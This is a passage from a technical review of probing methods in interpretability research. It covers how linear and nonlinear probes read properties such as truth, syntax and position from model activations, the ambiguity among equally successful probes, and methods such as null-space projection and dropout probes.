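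Kutluozen and colleagues applied these tests to six pretrained image models. A program drew the images, which showed four people and two animals in 10,000 scenes, each in two visual styles. The properties were the 12 coordinates of the figures' positions. Ordinary linear probes explained 86% to 91% of the variance in the positions. The positions explained only 17% to 26% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% to 3% in untrained copies of the models. Training had made the positions more prominent but had not produced anything close to a linear world model. In one family of models, probes were more accurate on the larger versions, but the positions explained a smaller share of the variance in those versions' activations.

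The paper reports that the probed properties explain at most 0.53 times as much of the variance in a model's activations as the best linear description with the same number of dimensions. This maximum comes from DINOv3-B/16, a self-supervised image model, on a benchmark of realistically rendered objects. The four-dimensional properties explained 19% of the variance in its activations, and no four-dimensional linear description could have explained more than 35%. The 0.53 is the ratio of these two percentages before rounding. It does not measure the accuracy of the ordinary probes, which explained 85% of the variance in the properties. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network that Kutluozen and colleagues left out of their counts, reached 0.55 on the drawn scenes.

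A share of about one half can occur even when the representation is exactly linear. In the three-coordinate network, where h = (y, y, z), the property z explains one third of the variance, which is half of the two thirds that any single property could explain at most. A high share is also inconclusive. On a benchmark of simple shapes, the factors explained 61% of the variance in an untrained DINOv3 and only 9% in the trained one, because the untrained network's activations varied almost entirely along one or two directions that followed simple features of the image. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat their tests as ways to rule out a linear world model of particular properties, not to establish one.

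One good linear probe is compatible with very different sets of other successful probes, so it leaves the form of the representation ambiguous, and this has some effect on predictions. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on DINOv3-B/16 in one visual style and tested them in another. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 in an untrained copy. Training had therefore produced part of what the probes found in both styles. Kutluozen and colleagues expect interventions along the directions such probes find to work on familiar inputs and degrade on unfamiliar ones, but they have not tested this.

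### Truth probes with similar accuracy and different effects

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on LLaMA-2 models to separate simple true statements from false ones. They fitted directions by logistic regression, by taking the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and by a third method that does not use truth labels. All three methods had very similar accuracy on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

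They then moved the activations along each direction to see whether the model would treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference of averages had a larger effect than the other two in seven of eight experimental conditions, often by a wide margin. This is an ambiguity of direction, because linear probes for the same property in the same model were about equally accurate but had different effects on the output. Consistent with this, Sadeghi and Becker later found that the best steering direction usually lies closer to the difference of averages than to the best probe.

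However, a large effect does not show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from text that was merely likely or unlikely. It classified true and false statements poorly, yet interventions along it worked surprisingly well, though less well than those along the truth directions. On the Spanish statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned, so the effect of making a statement seem more probable to the model could easily be mistaken for the effect of making it seem true.

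In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found many more truth directions in a single model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained logistic-regression probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. They also collected cases where the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user, and statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest.

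Probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the other four. They were close to chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on the answers that flattered the user and the statements made under the dishonesty instruction. A probe trained under the dishonesty instruction had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it mostly ranked false statements above true ones. However, a probe trained on all the data did about as well on each type as the best individual probe. There is therefore a direction that works on every type, but probes trained on one type did not find it. In this case, more varied data reduced the ambiguity about the property.

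Training on all the data did not reduce the ambiguity about direction. Ying and colleagues started from the probe trained this way and used the same kind of repeated deletion as Lasri and colleagues. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each separated true from false with high accuracy in all the domains. Real networks can therefore have something like the copies a and b in the three-coordinate example, but more than two of them.

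After deleting the first four general directions, Ying and colleagues trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were accurate in their own domain and fell towards chance in the others. Intervening with the domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while intervening with the general direction slightly reduced this relative confidence. The probe that generalised best was therefore a poor choice for changing the output. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model encodes a general truth direction but may not use it to produce true answers.

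### Different weights, similar scores

To compare probes by their scores instead of their weights, Ying and colleagues use the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the expression is the correlation between those scores. In the three-coordinate example, the probes (2, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a Mahalanobis cosine of 1 because both compute y on every input, even though their ordinary cosine is −0.45.

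In Llama-3.3-70B, the Mahalanobis cosine between two probes predicted how well one would do on the other's data with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so the loss had many flat axes. The high R² is not very surprising, since two probes whose scores are highly correlated will usually separate the same classes. But it confirms that much of the difference between weight vectors in this model has no effect on predictions on ordinary inputs.

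### Truth, likelihood and what a persona would say

Many directions separate true statements from false ones, which raises the question of whether any of them tracks truth itself. Marks and Tegmark used uncontroversial statements and acknowledged that they could not distinguish truth from common belief.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested another possible confusion in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B play historical characters, and prepared two kinds of false statement for each character. Statements of the first kind, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, would have seemed true to the character. Those of the second kind are on similar topics, but the character would have known they were false.

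A linear probe trained to distinguish falsehoods the character would have believed from falsehoods the character would have rejected had an accuracy of 95.2%. The cosine between its direction and that of a truth probe was −0.003. The two probes were trained on different labels, so they are not two successful probes for one property. The near-zero cosine also proves little by itself, since Ying and colleagues found perpendicular directions that all tracked truth. The truth probe's scores are better evidence. They averaged −1.10 for the falsehoods the character would have believed, −0.97 for those the character would have rejected, and +0.41 for statements that are true today and that the character would also have accepted. The truth probe hardly distinguished the two kinds of falsehood, which is good evidence that it does not simply detect what the character would say.

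A probe that tracks probability might also give a superseded theory a low score, because such a theory can be both false and improbable in modern text. Sturgeon and colleagues say that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They also report a modest link between probe scores and behavior. After a model trained to play a character had made a false claim, it stood by the claim when challenged about 7% of the time if the claim's probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% if the score was one standard deviation above. A probe for likelihood could show the same link.

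A probe's classifications also depend on how researchers label statements that are neither true nor false. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this on 21 open models, using statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. Some statements came from fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and others used invented names like "Norminsk". They first trained linear probes with only factually true statements labelled as true. Then they relabelled one group of fictional or invented statements as true, retrained the probes, and counted how many factually true statements in the test set the probes no longer classified as true.

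Relabelling invented statements generally caused more of these reversals than relabelling fictional ones. The real truths kept the same labels throughout, and only the boundary that the probe was trained to draw around them changed. This is again an ambiguity about the property, but a milder one than the others, because the competing probes were trained on different labels. The paper's most striking figures, in which models withdrew more than half of their earlier judgements, come from prompting experiments rather than probes.

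### When further training changes the direction

Some probe directions change very little when a model is trained further. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 question-and-answer examples for each of 30 characters, then trained a new truth probe on each resulting model. At layer 30, the new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original probe. For the Darwin model, the new and original probes' scores on 14,400 statements had a rank correlation of 0.99. The probes also led to the same conclusions.

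However, agreement between two probes does not show that either one detects truth. The truth probes were trained on plain text. When Sturgeon and colleagues put similar statements into a chat format, the original probe fell to chance at layers 24 to 30, although it still had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. A direction can therefore survive retraining but fail when the format changes, which is consistent with Noël's finding that resampling examples is a much easier test than changing the prompt.

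More disruptive training moved the truth direction further. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which can make a model's behavior harmful well outside medicine. At layer 56 of Llama, the new truth direction had a cosine of only about 0.58 with the old one. Both probes still showed that harmful falsehoods, especially about historical atrocities, had moved towards the region of true statements. The shifts were at least as large with the original probe as with the new one.

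Post-training can also separate a model's representations of different types of truth. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths were worse at detecting lies told to agree with a user in the chat version of Llama-70B (AUROC 0.62) than in the base version (0.74).

The choice of probe mattered for one of Sturgeon and colleagues' results. After they used a more intensive method to train the model on a written description of each character's voice and worldview, the cosine between the original and retrained probes' truth directions at layer 56 was 0.40, compared with 0.82 after the simpler character training. Both probes showed that falsehoods the character would have believed had moved towards "true", relative to falsehoods the character would have rejected. But only the retrained probe showed that modern truths the character's era rejected had moved towards "false". A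 test of the model's answers supported the retrained probe's result, since the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

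## Which successful probes could resemble the network's own reading

Many probes achieve a low loss, so a researcher who wants to model how a network reads its activations needs another criterion for choosing among them. For Harding, a plausible proxy is a probe that satisfies the constraints the downstream system places on how the network could decode the property. If the downstream system were a single linear layer, for example, a probe with three hidden layers would not be a plausible proxy. Harding's tests of representational claims use the set of successful proxies, which are the probes that are both successful and plausible.

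Harding requires probes to succeed because the tests measure what happens when a network that can decode the property well loses the information. The threshold for success matters because, if the network itself decodes the property imperfectly, requiring near-perfect predictions will exclude even a probe that matches the network on every input.

Harding does not expect any single probe to identify how the downstream system decodes a property. One probe would be enough if the system first computed that probe's prediction and then calculated its output from it. A researcher could then change the prediction directly and observe the effect on the output. Real downstream systems have no separate stage that computes a probe's prediction. Researchers can inspect every multiplication in them, but the same operations handle many properties at once, and none of them outputs, for example, the probability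 that a sentence's subject is singular. A model might also use one direction for grammatical number when it chooses a verb and another when it chooses between "he" and "they", in which case no single probe would describe both readings.

### The Linearity and Size Constraints

Harding draws two concrete constraints from experimental practice:

- **Linearity Constraint:** if a probe g is a plausible proxy, then g is linear, so that g(h(s)) = softmax(W h(s)) for some table of weights W.
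- **Size Constraint:** if a probe g is a plausible proxy, then there is no other plausible proxy g′ that is at least as successful as g, belongs to the same family and is strictly smaller.

For linear probes, size means the rank of W, the number of independent directions in activation space that the scores depend on. For multilayer probes, it means the sizes of the hidden layers. Harding calls both constraints defeasible, meaning that evidence about a particular model can overturn them, and does not claim that the list is complete. Another candidate constraint is that the downstream system does not decode by memorising, so control tasks are relevant to deciding which probes belong in the set.

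Suppose a researcher trains seven probes to predict which of 12 parts of speech a word belongs to, and counts a probe as successful if its loss is below 0.5 bits.

| Probe | Family | Size | Loss (bits) | Size Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | linear | rank 2 | 1.10 | passes |
| B | linear | rank 5 | 0.40 | passes |
| C | linear | rank 5 | 0.38 | passes |
| D | linear | rank 8 | 0.39 | fails because of C |
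| E | linear | rank 11 | 0.41 | fails because of B and C |
| F | multilayer | 20 hidden units | 0.35 | passes |
| G | multilayer | 200 hidden units | 0.36 | fails because of F |

Probe A passes the constraint because no probe in the table is smaller, but it is not successful. B passes even though C has a lower loss, because C is not strictly smaller than B. The constraint does not compare F with the linear probes because they belong to another family. The successful proxies are therefore B, C and F, or only B and C if the researcher also adopts the Linearity Constraint.

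D fails by only 0.01 bits, and a different test set could easily reverse that result. The constraint also doesn't narrow the choice among linear probes for a property with two labels. Their predictions depend on one direction θ, so one can write any of them with rank 1. In the three-coordinate network, every probe of the form (t, 1 − t, 0) satisfies both constraints, including (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0).

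### Accuracy against complexity

The Size Constraint follows *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), which proposes plotting each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and less complex. The optimal probes form a frontier, and a researcher can compare two sets of activations by comparing their frontiers.

Some researchers argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough on its own for choosing a probe. Choosing the most accurate probe amounts to ordinary research on how to solve the task. Choosing the simplest favours one-hot encodings, which give each word type its own vector and carry no information about context. These do well because the word alone is enough to get most of the easy cases right. For example, looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training data gives 86% accuracy on English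 parts of speech.

The frontiers gave odd results on easy tasks. In part-of-speech tagging for Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot encodings and fastText vectors, both of which ignore context, beat BERT at every level of complexity. For this comparison, Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity by the nuclear norm, which reflects the overall size of the weights in W. They concluded that the task was too easy. When they had probes predict the full syntactic structure of English sentences, and measured complexity by how well a probe could memorise shuffled labels, the area under the frontier was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText.

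*Pareto Probing* compares the activations of different models, whereas Harding wants to find models of one downstream system. A probe's good trade-off between accuracy and complexity is relevant to Harding's question only if the network makes a similar trade-off. Which probes make a good trade-off also depends on the measure of complexity, as Pimentel and colleagues stress. A probe on the Pareto frontier for rank may not be on the frontier for the nuclear norm.

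### Do networks read their activations linearly?

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the usual arguments for and against linear probes. The arguments for them are that a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable by its last layer, and that a more expressive probe may simply learn the task. The paper's example of the second point is image captioning systems that train a language model on top of a frozen image encoder. The language model plainly learns to write captions, though one could call it a probe. The argument against linear probes is that networks are highly nonlinear, and their earlier layers do not have to make anything linearly separable.

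*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) makes a more ambitious argument for linearity. In a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, attention layers pass information between positions through linear maps. The last step of a generative model multiplies the activation vector by an unembedding matrix to score each possible next word. The paper claims that any property decoded through such a linear interface must lie in the same subspace in every context.

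To prove this, suppose the part of the output that depends on the property is a weighted sum w·h. If two contexts give the same value, then w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0, where h₁ and h₂ are now the whole activation vectors in those contexts. The vectors therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to w, and only the component along w affects this part of the output.

However, the proof assumes that the property is linearly decodable from the interface's output. For the unembedding matrix, this is hardly more than assuming that a perfect linear probe exists. The matrix has far more rows than columns, and if its columns are linearly independent, every weighted sum of the activations is also a weighted sum of the word scores. The theorem does not establish whether a network decodes any particular property linearly.

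Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small multilayer network. This network solved about 95% of validation problems, but a linear probe on the same activations solved only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

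This supports the claim that a linear output layer pushes a model towards linear structure. It is also a clear case where the Linearity Constraint would exclude the right probes, because the downstream system was nonlinear. In an ordinary transformer, everything before the last step feeds into some nonlinear component. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not cover properties that work through nonlinear gating, such as calculating how much attention each position gives to the others.

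Researchers have found several properties that do not correspond to a single direction. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week on a circle, several models represent numbers on a spiral during addition, and a recurrent network represents the positions of tokens in concentric layers.

Not all of these count against the Linearity Constraint. If the seven days lie evenly around a circle, a rank-2 linear probe with one row of weights pointing towards each day classifies them all correctly, because each day gets its highest score from its own row. A linear probe could succeed for the same reason when the division model arranged its numbers in a circle. But no weighted sum of the coordinates separates an inner ring from a concentric ring around it, although a sum of the squared coordinates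 does.

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong property. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were 62–75% accurate at predicting whether a stone was black or white, but reached 99% accuracy at predicting whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

The survey recommends making claims about linearity only for a stated model, layer, property and dataset, which is sensible for the Linearity Constraint too. The constraint is well motivated at the last layer, where the downstream system is linear apart from the softmax. At earlier layers it is a guess about each property, though often a good one. The formal results that Lee and colleagues review all concern the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers, and there is no settled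 explanation for this.

### Copying the architecture of the next component

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, avoid a general ruling on linearity. They propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the activations. For a linear output layer, this gives a linear probe. For an attention head, the component that decides how much weight one position gives to another, it gives a probe that scores pairs of words:

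score(i, j) = (K hᵢ)·(Q hⱼ)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activation vectors at positions i and j, and K and Q are weight matrices. The score multiplies coordinates of one vector by coordinates of the other, so it is not a linear function of the two vectors together. The probe turns the scores into attention weights and gives each possible syntax tree a probability proportional to the product of the attention weights on its links.

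A probe with new tables K and Q, trained to predict the trees of English sentences, extracted 28.0 bits of information from layer 7 of BERT, out of an estimated 31.2 bits in the trees. A version that required K and Q to be equal, modelled on earlier probes for syntax, extracted at most 23 bits. Researchers can therefore underestimate the information available to the network if they restrict a probe more tightly than the architecture does.

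But Pimentel and colleagues also put the weights from BERT's own attention heads into the same formula, and none of the heads produced anything close to a syntax tree. Several heads may jointly compute the tree, or the heads may not use this information. Copying a component's architecture gives a family of probes. At most one of them matches the network's own reading, and we don't know which one.

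The principle is also hard to apply to a whole downstream system. A probe with the architecture of BERT's last six layers would be so expressive that we could learn little from its success, for the same reason as in the captioning example.

### Families that do not depend on the choice of coordinates

The coordinates of an activation vector are partly arbitrary. If a network computes its scores as Λh, where h is its final activation vector and Λ is its output matrix, then a network with activation vectors Ah and output matrix ΛA⁻¹ computes the same scores for any invertible matrix A. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove the converse. Suppose two networks with linear output layers give the same scores on every input, both output matrices have full rank, and the activation vectors span the whole space. Then an invertible linear map turns one network's final activation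 vectors into the other's. If the output layers include constants, the map may include a shift, which makes it affine.

Lee and Kondor infer that a family of probes should be stable under affine maps. If a probe belongs to the family, then after an affine change of coordinates, the probe that gives the same scores should belong to it too. Otherwise a property could seem decodable in one network and not in another that computes the same thing. The family of probes with only one nonzero weight is not stable in this way. For example, if h = (a, b), the weights (1, 0) give the score a. In the coordinates (a + b, a − b), the weights must be (½, ½) to give the same score.

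They also want probes to be shallow, so they require the family to be a linear space of finite dimension. This means that sums and multiples of its members are also members, and that finitely many coefficients specify each one. They prove that the only nonzero families of continuous scoring functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes with a constant term. Degree 2 adds squares and products of coordinates, which raises the number of coefficients per score from 769 to 296,065 when there are 768 coordinates.

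A probe that uses products of coordinates can learn the same-sign rule that linear probes fail on, because the product of two coordinates is positive when their signs match. In Lee and Kondor's simulation of this rule, quadratic probes were right every time. Lee and Kondor also predicted whether a subject and a verb had the same grammatical number in three Pythia language models, where a restricted quadratic rule raised the AUROC from 0.73–0.76 to 0.90–0.96. But the rule used the scores of linear probes at each word as its input, so the comparison of the two words may have come entirely from the rule. The result is therefore weak evidence that the downstream system compares them in this way.

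Stability is a good test of a complexity measure. An invertible change of coordinates leaves the rank of W unchanged but can change its nuclear norm, so rank is the safer choice for the Size Constraint. Stability is less useful as a guide to which probes are plausible proxies, because the proof applies only to the last layer, and Lee and Kondor say the symmetries of earlier layers may be different. If the next operation acts on each coordinate separately, as many nonlinear steps do, mixing the coordinates would change the computation.

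Stability also does not favour polynomials over multilayer probes. A multilayer probe of fixed width can absorb an affine map into its first-layer weights, so the family of such probes is stable too. Lee and Kondor's theorem excludes this family only because adding two of its probes can produce a wider one. Within the linear family, stability does not favour (0, 1, 0) over (1, 0, 0).

### Whether the definition is circular

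A researcher needs the set of successful proxies to find out whether and how a network uses a property. But a probe is a plausible proxy if it could resemble the way the network decodes the property, and how the network does that is part of what the researcher is trying to discover.

Harding treats which probes belong in the set as an open problem, and expects theory and evidence about particular models to refine the set. This reply is reasonable when the evidence is independent of the probing experiment itself. For example, researchers know a model's architecture before they train any probes, and they can learn from other experiments whether the model tends to read similar properties linearly.

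A researcher also needs to know less than the objection implies. Harding's ablate condition requires an intervention to make every successful proxy for the target property less certain. An intervention that does this for every member of a set that is too large also does it for the right set within it. The researcher therefore needs a set that includes the network's own reading, but does not need to know which member that is.

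The three-coordinate network shows how this works. Let the set contain every probe (t, 1 − t, 0), and suppose an intervention changes the first two coordinates to a′ and b′. Each probe's score, which was 1 or −1, becomes

b′ + t(a′ − b′)

This can be closer to zero than before for every value of t only if a′ and b′ are equal and lie strictly between −1 and 1. Every intervention that meets the condition must therefore move b, the coordinate that the network reads, closer to zero. The most thorough one sets both coordinates to zero, which destroys the output. The researcher correctly concludes that the network uses y, without knowing where the network reads it.

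However, a set of plausible proxies can be too large to be useful. A probe's success depends only on its average loss over the test set, so if every possible function counted as a plausible proxy, then for any altered vector, some successful probe would be completely certain about it. No intervention could then meet the ablate condition. The set therefore needs some constraint, but a mistaken constraint may exclude the network's own reading.

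The repeated deletion that Lasri and colleagues used on BERT carries this risk because it relies on linear probes and so assumes the Linearity Constraint. Harding points to evidence that a nonlinear probe can still recover a property after this procedure. If the network still performs well after the deletion, it may not use the property, or it may read it nonlinearly. A researcher who cited the result as evidence that the network ignores the property would be assuming the constraint, so using the result to defend the constraint would be circular. Only evidence that does not depend on linear probes can remove this circularity.

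### Proxies and locators

Researchers also use probes to decide which part of a network to study, because intervening on every component for every property would take too much work. Harding describes locating information in this way as a separate role for probes. Very expressive probes succeed at many layers, but less expressive ones often succeed only in a run of neighbouring layers, which are natural places to look for a representation.

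A probe used as a locator need not resemble the downstream system. A researcher may use low-rank linear probes to find the layers where a property is easiest to extract, even while believing that the network reads it nonlinearly. Using only simple probes then gives a common standard for comparing layers. Many of the arguments for simple probes are stronger when the probes are locators than when they are proxies. The frontiers in *Pareto Probing*, which compare sets of activations, also suit locators better.

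A probe used as a locator can still miss information that the network can use. In the division experiment, a search with linear probes would probably have missed activations from which the network's own output component got 95% of the answers right.

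## Approximating the set of successful proxies

Harding's tests require a condition to hold for every successful proxy, but there are usually infinitely many of these, and a researcher can train only some of them. If none of the trained proxies resembles the way the network itself decodes a property, an intervention may appear to have removed that property even though the network can still decode it.

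Harding suggests training several successful probes that meet the constraints on plausible proxies, treating them as samples from the whole set, and counting the condition as verified once enough of them pass. Cross-validation is a precedent, since it uses a few ways of splitting the data to support a conclusion about all of them. Training extra probes takes little compute, because the researcher runs the large network only once per sentence and can train every probe on the stored activation vectors. The strength of the evidence depends on how the researcher samples the probes.

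### What a sample of probes can establish

Changing the random seed does not produce different probes for one of the most common kinds, logistic regression with an L2 penalty (a penalty on the sum of squared weights). Its cross-entropy loss is convex in the weights, so the loss at the midpoint of two weight vectors is never higher than the average of their losses. The penalty at the midpoint of two different vectors is strictly lower than the average of their penalties. If two different vectors shared the lowest total of loss and penalty, their midpoint would have a lower total, which is impossible. So there is only one optimum, and training with 30 seeds returns the same probe each time, apart from small numerical errors.

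Multilayer probes vary with the random seed. On a task of classifying the meanings of prepositions, Zhou and Srikumar found that accuracy differed by up to about 8% between training runs of the same classifier.

For linear probes, the researcher could resample the training sentences instead. This gives different probes when data are scarce, but it does not help when the activations hold redundant copies of a property. In the three-coordinate network, where h = (y, y, z) and the downstream system reads only the second coordinate, an L2 penalty gives the two copies of y equal weight in every resample. Suppose the researcher trains 30 such probes and tests an intervention that turns (y, y, z) into (−y, y, z). The two copies now cancel, so all 30 probes become almost completely uncertain about y, but the output does not change because the second coordinate is the same. The researcher would wrongly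 conclude that the network does not use y.

Even a varied sample gives only a statistical guarantee. If a share p of the probes would fail the condition, the chance that n independently drawn probes all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failing share:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 probes, the bound is about 9.5%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 probes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The condition is supposed to hold for all successful proxies, so even a very small failing share could include the one that matters. The bound also applies only to probes drawn in the same way as the sample. In the example above, the condition fails for every perfect probe (t, 1 − t, 0) with t ≤ 0 or t ≥ 1, including the network's own reading, (0, 1, 0), but the researcher would never draw any of these probes, however large the sample.

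Fairness researchers face the same difficulty. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang et al., 2025) describes several ways to sample near-optimal models when there are too many to list, including changing the seed, resampling the data and using dropout. In its healthcare case study, the sampled models missed many equally useful and less discriminatory ways of allocating places in a programme. Sampling was only one of several causes, so the study does not show how much it contributed.

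### Iterative null-space projection

One way to get different probes is to delete what each probe uses before training the next, as Lasri and colleagues did with BERT. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed this method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), to remove information such as gender from word and text vectors. For a property with two labels, each round trains a new linear probe with weight vector θ and replaces each vector h with h − (θ·h / θ·θ) θ. That probe then gives every input the same score. The rounds stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

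For a two-label property, each round removes one dimension. With more than two labels, each round removes every direction that is a weighted sum of the rows of the probe's weight matrix W. Directions removed in different rounds are perpendicular, because the altered vectors have no component along the earlier directions, so using those directions cannot improve the probe's predictions. All the removals combine into a single matrix, which the researcher can apply to any new activation vector.

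In the three-coordinate network, if the first probe is (2, −1, 0), deleting its direction leaves (0.6y, 1.2y, z). The next probe must then be proportional to (1, 2, 0), and deleting its direction leaves (0, 0, z). After two rounds, all the infinitely many perfect linear probes for y give a score of zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors, a kind of static word embedding. They labelled words as male-biased, female-biased or neutral by their position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A linear classifier separated the male-biased words from the female-biased ones perfectly, as expected from how the labels were made. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", left it at 80.7%. Retraining therefore found many directions that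 people would not have thought to check.

However, a small multilayer classifier could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds, because the stopping rule covers only linear probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes a nonlinear version that uses the gradients of a neural probe to move each vector onto the probe's decision boundary. This extends the search to nonlinear probes, but it does not show that every other nonlinear probe would fail.

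The stopping rule also concerns the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that in a collection of biographies, gender might be unrecoverable overall but recoverable among the nurses. To reduce this risk, they sometimes train each round's probe on examples from a single, randomly chosen profession.

INLP can take many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies, although the vectors have only 768 coordinates. The probes in the last rounds are barely better than guessing, so they would not count as successful under any demanding threshold. INLP therefore deletes more than Harding's ablate condition requires, and the deletions may affect other properties, as a later section discusses.

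### Dropout probes

INLP handles redundant copies one at a time. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape et al., 2022) instead tries to make a single probe use all the copies at once, by setting a random selection of the activation vector's coordinates to zero at each training step. A probe that relies on one copy does badly whenever that copy is missing, so training favours probes that spread their weight across the copies.

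The three-coordinate example shows how this works. Suppose that each coordinate survives with probability q, and that the probe gives weights w₁ and w₂ to the two copies of y. With squared loss and no weight on z, the expected loss is

½[(q(w₁ + w₂) − 1)² + q(1 − q)(w₁² + w₂²)]

The first term depends only on the sum of the weights. For any given sum, the second is smallest when the weights are equal. Dropout therefore acts much like an L2 penalty here, except that it would still take half of the score from each copy if one copy were stored on a larger scale.

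Tucker and colleagues first checked whether BERT stores syntax redundantly. They estimated how much information its fourth-layer activations contain about a word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree. The first 384 coordinates contained about 2.2 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), the other 384 contained 2.6, and all 768 together contained 2.7. If none of this information had been in both halves, the total would have been at least 4.8.

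They then used sentences with two possible structures. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", the missing verb should be singular if "the dog" begins a new clause and plural if "the girl and the dog" belong together. They adjusted the activation vectors by gradient descent until a probe predicted one of the two structures, and then let the rest of the model fill in the verb. They compared probes for a word's depth in the syntax tree with probes for the distance between two words in the tree. When the probes were trained without dropout, adjustments based on depth probes had little or no effect on BERT's choice of verb. When the probes were trained with 40% of the coordinates set to zero, adjustments based on either kind of probe had much larger effects, and moved BERT towards the verb form that fits the chosen structure.

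Earlier work with ordinary probes had found no evidence that a question-answering version of BERT used syntax. With dropout probes, however, changing the syntactic structure affected the model's answers to questions such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?"

The probes trained with dropout were worse at predicting syntax, so the larger effects did not come from greater accuracy. They might have come partly from a larger disturbance to the activations, but a general disturbance would not explain why adjusting towards the correct structure improved the model's answers on another set of 288 questions. Two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another showed no effect with any probe. This negative result is more convincing than one from ordinary probes, but dropout encourages a probe to use every copy without ensuring that it does.

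Harding suggests that one dropout probe might approximate the behavior of all successful proxies. This is plausible if the researcher uses the probe to design the intervention. In the three-coordinate network, following the dropout probe's gradient changes both copies of y equally, so it changes the score of every perfect probe by the same amount. But one dropout probe isn't enough to check an arbitrary intervention. For example, changing (y, y, z) to (−y, y, z) makes the dropout probe's prediction completely uncertain but doesn't change the value of y that the network itself reads.

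The probe found with dropout also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the network stored (a, a + b, c) instead of (a, b, c), the first two coordinates would be y and 2y, and the dropout probe would have weights proportional to (1, ½, 0). Moving the activations against this direction to weaken the signal would lower a but raise b. A downstream system that recovers b by subtracting the first coordinate from the second would receive a stronger signal, so a researcher who relied on this probe could still get a false negative.

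### DirectProbe

Zhou and Srikumar try to describe all the boundaries that fit the training labels without training any classifiers. Their method, DirectProbe, groups the labelled activation vectors into clusters:

1. Treat each training example as a separate cluster.
2. Find the two clusters with the same label whose centres are closest.
3. Merge them, unless the smallest convex region that contains both would overlap the region of a cluster with a different label. In that case, mark the pair and try the next closest.
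4. Stop when no more merges are possible.

DirectProbe checks whether two regions overlap by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. It looks for a weight vector w and a constant c such that w·h + c is at least 1 for every vector h in one cluster and at most −1 for every vector h in the other. Such a w and c exist exactly when the regions do not overlap.

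If there are as many clusters as labels, a straight boundary can separate any two labels. Zhou and Srikumar used a dataset with 17 part-of-speech labels and found 17 clusters in four of the five models they tested. In the fifth, RoBERTa-large, they found 1,487. But a linear classifier still got 99.97% of the training examples right in RoBERTa-large, compared with 100% in the others. Most researchers would call all five probes successful, so the number of clusters greatly exaggerates the difference between RoBERTa-large and the other models. Zhou and Srikumar kept clusters of only one or two points, which they note could be discarded as noise.

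Wider gaps between clusters leave more room for different boundaries. After Zhou and Srikumar trained BERT further on a task about the semantic relation between two nouns, the smallest gap grew from 0.42 to 4.73, while the accuracy of the best classifier rose only from 86.9% to 90.0%. Larger activations may explain part of this growth, because the distances depend on scale. Still, the result suggests that training a model on a property can make the choice of probe less constrained.

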